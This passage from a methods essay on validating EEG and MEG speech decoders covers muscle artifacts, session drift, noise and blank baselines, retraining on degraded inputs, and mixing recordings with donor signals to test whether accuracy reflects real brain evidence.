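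Avoiding this requires electrodes on the face. The tester can estimate how strongly the muscle signal appears at each scalp electrode, treat that part as $e$ in the formula above, and dilute only the rest. The face electrodes are still needed if people imagine speaking instead. *An Approach to Simultaneous Acquisition of Real-Time MRI Video* (2026), which combines EEG with muscle recordings and MRI, reports small movements of the soft palate while a participant only imagined saying "ama".

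The reverse test, removing the muscle signal, is easy to get wrong. EEG software often subtracts the average of all channels from each one. In one dataset that Adeika and Osuagwu examined, the average included a dedicated muscle channel, so the subtraction added the muscle signal, at −1/68 of its strength, to each of the 68 channels. Deleting the muscle channel would leave those traces in the rest, but subtracting the mean of the remaining scalp channels removes them. In one analysis of the same dataset, a decoder distinguished imagined speech from rest with 70.5% accuracy before this correction and 50.3% after it (chance is 50%).

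If a dataset has no muscle recordings, frequency can provide a clue, because muscle activity extends to much higher frequencies than most of the brain activity that EEG detects. In another dataset, accuracy on five imagined phrases rose from 26.4% at 8 to 13 Hz to 38.2% at 62 to 100 Hz, with chance at 20%. A tester could replace only the frequencies below 20 Hz with a donor's and check whether the accuracy persists. If it does, that would suggest the model relies on muscle activity but not prove it, since some brain activity also lies above 20 Hz.

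A decoder's failure on eye or muscle channels is weak evidence that they contain no cue, because the decoder may be too insensitive to detect one. Adeika and Osuagwu added an artificial difference between words to real EEG. When this difference was largest, a simple model based on the power in each frequency band identified the word 98.1% of the time, while a small neural network was right only 28.8% of the time (chance was 25%). These channels are therefore worth testing with several kinds of decoder.

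### Slow drift

Recordings also change over a session, for example as people tire or shift position. A model can use these changes as a shortcut when time predicts the answer. In the dataset with the Spanish words, each session began with 40 trials of speaking, followed by 80 of inner speech and 80 of visualising the word's meaning. Adeika and Osuagwu distinguished inner speech from visualisation with 86.0% accuracy before they noticed that the trial number alone gave 100%.

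They then compared only the last trials before the switch with the first trials after it, to keep the two groups close in time. But the switch coincided with a break in recording. Across other breaks, where the task stayed the same, a decoder could distinguish trials before the break from trials after it with up to 63.3% accuracy. Attenuation cannot solve this problem, because the other task has no donors from the same part of the session. The experiment would need new recordings with the tasks interleaved.

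The running example has a milder form of this risk. Stories unfold in order, so the time within a session could reveal which passage was playing. Zhang and colleagues assign stretches of audio to the training and test sets at random, which places many test passages between training passages from the same recording. The encoder could learn to associate the state of the recording at a given time with the kind of audio played around then. The donors need not come from the same part of the session, so the mixing would dilute this cue too.

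A tester could preserve drift by replacing the recording with noise that matches the relations between sensors in the few minutes around each query, instead of their average over the whole dataset. Adding back the recording's slow trend would preserve gradual shifts in level. Real recordings from the same few minutes would be less suitable replacements, because they would contain responses to neighbouring passages of the same story.

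The choice of test data can also reduce the risk. Semenkov and colleagues train on three stories and the opening parts of a fourth, then test on the fourth story's last seven parts, so no training passages lie between the test passages. Holding out whole sessions, as Zhang and colleagues do in their additional test with 7,011 candidates, removes drift peculiar to one session but not changes that recur in every session, such as growing fatigue. If all sessions play the stories in the same order, fatigue will be associated with the same passages each time, and only sessions with a different order can separate the effects of fatigue from those of the passages.

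## When accuracy falls because the altered input is unfamiliar

A fall in accuracy can mislead because some shortcuts fade along with the evidence, and also because neural networks often perform badly on inputs unlike their training data. An encoder trained only on MEG could produce almost any output when given Gaussian noise. Its accuracy may therefore fall because the degraded input is unfamiliar rather than because it contains less evidence.

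This is why Yang and colleagues warn in their survey that failure on a noise control alone is weak evidence that a decoder uses the brain signal. Success on noise doesn't raise the same doubt, because unfamiliar input doesn't help a model find the right answer.

### Noise, shuffled predictions and no signal

The effect is easiest to measure in a system that has a second source of information. After removing the timing shortcut from word decoding, Jayalath and Parker Jones built a system that decodes short requests a patient might make, such as asking for water. For each word in the sentence, it takes five MEG recordings of a person hearing that word and scores 92 possible words by their similarity to the network's average prediction. A language model scores how plausible each sentence is. The system then searches for the sentence $y = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$ with the highest total

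$$S(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(w_i) + 0.5\,\log p(y),$$

where $A_i(w_i)$ is the brain score of word $w_i$ at position $i$ and $p(y)$ is the language model's probability for the sentence. The researchers chose the weight of 0.5 on separate sentences, using real recordings.

They tested the system on 100 sentences with four kinds of brain input. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence, so lower is better.

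| Brain input | Word error rate | Increase over real recordings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 36.6% | |
| None (language model alone) | 73.8% | 37.2 |
| Real predictions, shuffled among the words | 88.3% | 51.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 97.1% | 60.5 |

The brain signal seems to add 60.5 points of accuracy when compared with noise, but it adds only 37.2 when compared with no signal. The other 23.3 points arise because the noise causes errors on words that the language model would have got right on its own, even though the noise has the same mean and variance as real recordings at every sensor and time point.

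Noise lowers accuracy because it still produces nonzero brain scores, which can outweigh the language model's scores. Suppose the language model gives "help" four times the probability of "water" at some position. The weighted advantage of "help" is 0.5 × ln 4 = 0.69, so "help" is chosen if there are no brain scores. The brain score is the similarity multiplied by at least 20, so if noise happens to make "water" more similar by 0.05, "water" gains at least 1.0 and is chosen instead.

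The multiplier rises from about 20 to 61 as the five predictions for a word agree more closely. If the network produces much the same prediction for every noise window, the multiplier will be near its maximum even though the scores are meaningless. Shuffled predictions mostly belong to different words and should agree less, which may be why they reduce accuracy less.

Shuffled recordings are still real recordings, so the network's input is familiar, yet the result is 14.5 points worse than with no signal. Most of the damage from noise could therefore come from misleading scores in general, with only the remaining 8.8 points specific to noise.

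A tester should therefore report a baseline without the input alongside any result with a replacement. An attenuation plot can show this baseline as a horizontal line. For this system, the error rate would probably cross the line at 73.8% before α reached 0, because the language model's weight of 0.5 suits strong evidence. With only one recording per word, the best weight was 1.5. Beyond the crossing, the system makes more errors with the brain input than without it, and a further rise in errors no longer measures lost evidence.

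With the older decoder of d'Ascoli and colleagues in place of the new one, the error rate on real recordings was 79.4%, which is worse than the language model alone. That decoder would have looked useful if it had been compared only with a noise baseline of 97%.

The baseline also has to match the full system in everything except the missing input. The language model alone has an error rate of 73.8% with a prompt about a patient talking to hospital staff, but 97.3% when the prompt is just "Sentence:". The full system uses the hospital prompt, so comparing it with the 97.3% baseline would attribute the prompt's contribution to the brain signal.

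In the running example, baseline accuracy without input is at chance, and noise can hardly push it lower. Unfamiliarity matters more at the intermediate settings, where it could make accuracy fall faster than the amount of evidence does.

### Altering something irrelevant by the same amount

One way to test whether unfamiliarity lowers accuracy is to make an equally large change to a part of the input that shouldn't matter. *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (Muhamath, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, which answers questions about images. The questions were about an object's colour, identity, material or shape. A grey rectangle covered more of the object's bounding box in each step, from none of it to all of it. In the control, a rectangle of the same width and height covered another part of the image.

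| Area covered | Accuracy, original image | Accuracy, fully covered | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in question | 64.1% | 35.9% | 28.2 |
| Elsewhere, same size | 64.1% | 63.5% | 0.6 |

The smaller drop is a net loss of one correct answer in 170. The difference between the two drops is 27.6 points, with a 95% interval from 20.0 to 34.7. A grey rectangle by itself therefore does almost no harm to accuracy, so the larger drop must be related to where the rectangle is.

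A search placed each control rectangle as far as possible from the object in question, with barely any overlap, and where it covered as little as possible of other labelled objects. Only 32 of the 170 control rectangles avoided labelled objects altogether, so Muhamath calls the areas "non-critical" rather than background. The comparison leaves out another six questions for which there was no suitable place.

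A grey rectangle over a red shirt hides the colour, but it could also suggest that the shirt is grey. The control doesn't test for this, because a rectangle elsewhere has no such effect on the answer. Blurring the object instead lowered accuracy by 21.6 points, compared with 28.2 for the rectangle. Blur also leaves much of the colour visible, so the difference doesn't show how much of the 28.2-point drop came from a misleading mask.

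### A blank with the same layout

When a test removes a whole input, a blank of the same size can take its place. *Does More Retrieved Evidence Help Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Diffusion Language Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions from images of document pages. Adding a second page changes both the information and the number of images the model processes. To separate these two effects, the paper compares each added page with a white image of the same dimensions, which the model divides into the same arrangement of pieces.

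On questions about charts, adding a conflicting second page reduced the accuracy of the model's initial answer from 65.0% to 41.1%. Adding a matched blank or a second copy of the correct page had a much smaller effect, so the drop came mainly from the conflicting content, not from the extra image.

Wang and colleagues also compared the blank with two other replacements. Their system adds a second page only if it makes the model more certain than the replacement does, so a better replacement should lead to better page choices. Accuracy was 30.60% with the blank, 29.56% with a page of shuffled patches, 29.12% with an unrelated real page and 29.96% with no second page. Only the blank improved on using a single page, but it led the other two replacements by just 26 and 37 questions out of 2,500, with one run each.

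A blank input is useful only if it lacks the signal and resembles inputs the model has seen before. Document models have probably processed plenty of white space. A flat line on all 208 sensors has the right dimensions for an MEG encoder but resembles no real recording. A recording made in silence, suggested earlier as a donor, would be a better blank. Matching the layout doesn't guarantee a neutral comparison either. In their formal analysis, Wang and colleagues must separately assume that the page and the blank leave the model equally uncertain about everything except which page to follow.

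### Retraining on degraded inputs

Training a new model on degraded inputs makes them familiar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach to test methods that rank the pixels of an image by importance. The researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A frozen network's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images degraded in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images evidently remained, and about 63 of the 76 lost points came from the frozen network's inability to use it.

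Frozen models can even depend on features that contain no information about the answer. In an artificial dataset, only 4 of 16 features were informative. When Hooker and colleagues removed the other 12 first, a frozen linear model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until the informative features began to go. An invented case with three features shows how this can happen. Let $z$ be a quantity whose sign the model must predict and $\eta$ some interference, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, with

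$$x_1 = \frac{z}{10} + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta.$$

The features $x_2$ and $x_3$ contain no information about $z$, but a model can use either one to cancel the interference, since $10(x_1 - x_2) = z$. If a tester replaces $x_2$ with its average, zero, the frozen model computes $z + 10\eta$ and gets the sign right only 53% of the time. A retrained model can subtract $x_3$ instead and get the sign right every time.

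An MEG encoder may use some sensors to cancel background activity that they share with other sensors. Altering those sensors could then reduce accuracy even if they pick up no response to speech. This complicates the use of irrelevant alterations as a control, because the model can depend on parts of the input that contain no evidence about the speech.

Retraining still tests what a new model can learn rather than what the original model uses, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge and *GANMEX* (2020) points out. If a dataset contains a brain response and a muscle signal that each identify the word, removing the brain response may not lower a retrained model's accuracy, even if the original model relied entirely on that response.

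Retraining works well for ruling out a specific mismatch. The decoder of d'Ascoli and colleagues had learned from sentences with overlapping windows, whereas the patient requests consisted of separately recorded words without overlap. This difference might have explained its high error rate of 79.4%. When Jayalath and Parker Jones retrained it on sentences without overlap, the error rate was still 79.2%, so unfamiliarity was not the main problem.

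Retraining takes a lot of compute because every setting needs its own models. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still counts the method among the more defensible ones because it explicitly addresses the change in the inputs. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) discusses an alternative that needs less compute, which is to train a single model on inputs with varying amounts of corruption. Training an encoder on mixtures at many values of α would make them all familiar inputs, but the test would then describe this new encoder and not the published one.

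Later criticism concerns what a drop in accuracy after retraining measures. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted a given share of each image at random, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle, and compared the results. The table shows the retrained models' accuracy on bird photographs.

| Share deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
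| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Neither method uses any knowledge of the model or the bird, yet at 50% the results differ by 43 points. A network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing head. Song and colleagues also blurred the importance maps from several ranking methods. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet the blurred maps gave lower retrained accuracy, which counts as a better score, in 76 of 81 comparisons.

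Controls that alter something irrelevant therefore need to match the alteration's shape as well as its size, as Muhamath's did. In MEG, deleting a continuous half-second of signal would probably remove more information than deleting the same number of scattered time points.

### How familiar is a mixture of two recordings?

Using real donors instead of noise makes unfamiliar input considerably less of a problem. Noise makes the input more unfamiliar as α falls, but with a donor the input is an ordinary recording at both ends of the curve. Unfamiliarity therefore cannot explain why R@1 is only 0.1% at α = 0.

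The mixtures in between may still be unfamiliar, although both parts are real, because the encoder never had to separate two combined recordings in training. A mixture contains responses to two stretches of speech instead of one. A three-second mixture also usually contains six to eight heartbeats, in two unrelated rhythms, instead of three or four. If the person's head was in a different position in the donor recording, activity from the same brain area will also appear in two different patterns across the sensors.

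Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliar input has little effect when real donors are used, because the real-donor curve stays close to the one for score permutation, which never alters the encoder's input. But unfamiliar input may partly explain why phase randomisation lowers accuracy so much more.

The agreement for real donors could also be a coincidence. Covariance-matched noise lowers R@1 less than score permutation does, probably because the encoder filters out some of the noise. The encoder might also filter out part of the donor's background, and the accuracy this preserves could roughly equal the accuracy lost because the mixture is unfamiliar.

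A more direct test, which Zhang and colleagues did not run, would mix each query with another recording of the same audio. Because the mixing is identical, the input should be about as unusual, but the donor recording would now support the correct answer. If nobody heard the audio more than twice, then 22 of the 27 people heard it twice, so 44 of the 49 recordings of each window have a partner from the same person.

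If the encoder handles mixtures well, accuracy should rise. At α = 0.5, two identical responses would add up to 1.41 times the original amplitude, while unrelated background activity would stay at its usual strength. The simple score model used earlier predicts an R@1 of roughly 85% in this case, compared with 44.1% for a single recording. Responses to two hearings are never identical, so the true figure would be lower. But if accuracy fell below 44.1%, the mixing itself would be reducing accuracy, and part of the drop with mismatched donors would not be due to lost evidence.

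A quicker check uses only the scores from the original control. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how incomplete inputs can push a classifier towards particular answers, such as "healthy", and measures this by the shift in the classifier's overall distribution of predictions. In the running example, a tester could count how often each of the 1,464 candidates ranks first at every α and compare the counts with those for intact recordings. If a few candidates took most of the first places at α = 0.5, the encoder would be responding to the mixtures in much the same way whatever speech they contained.
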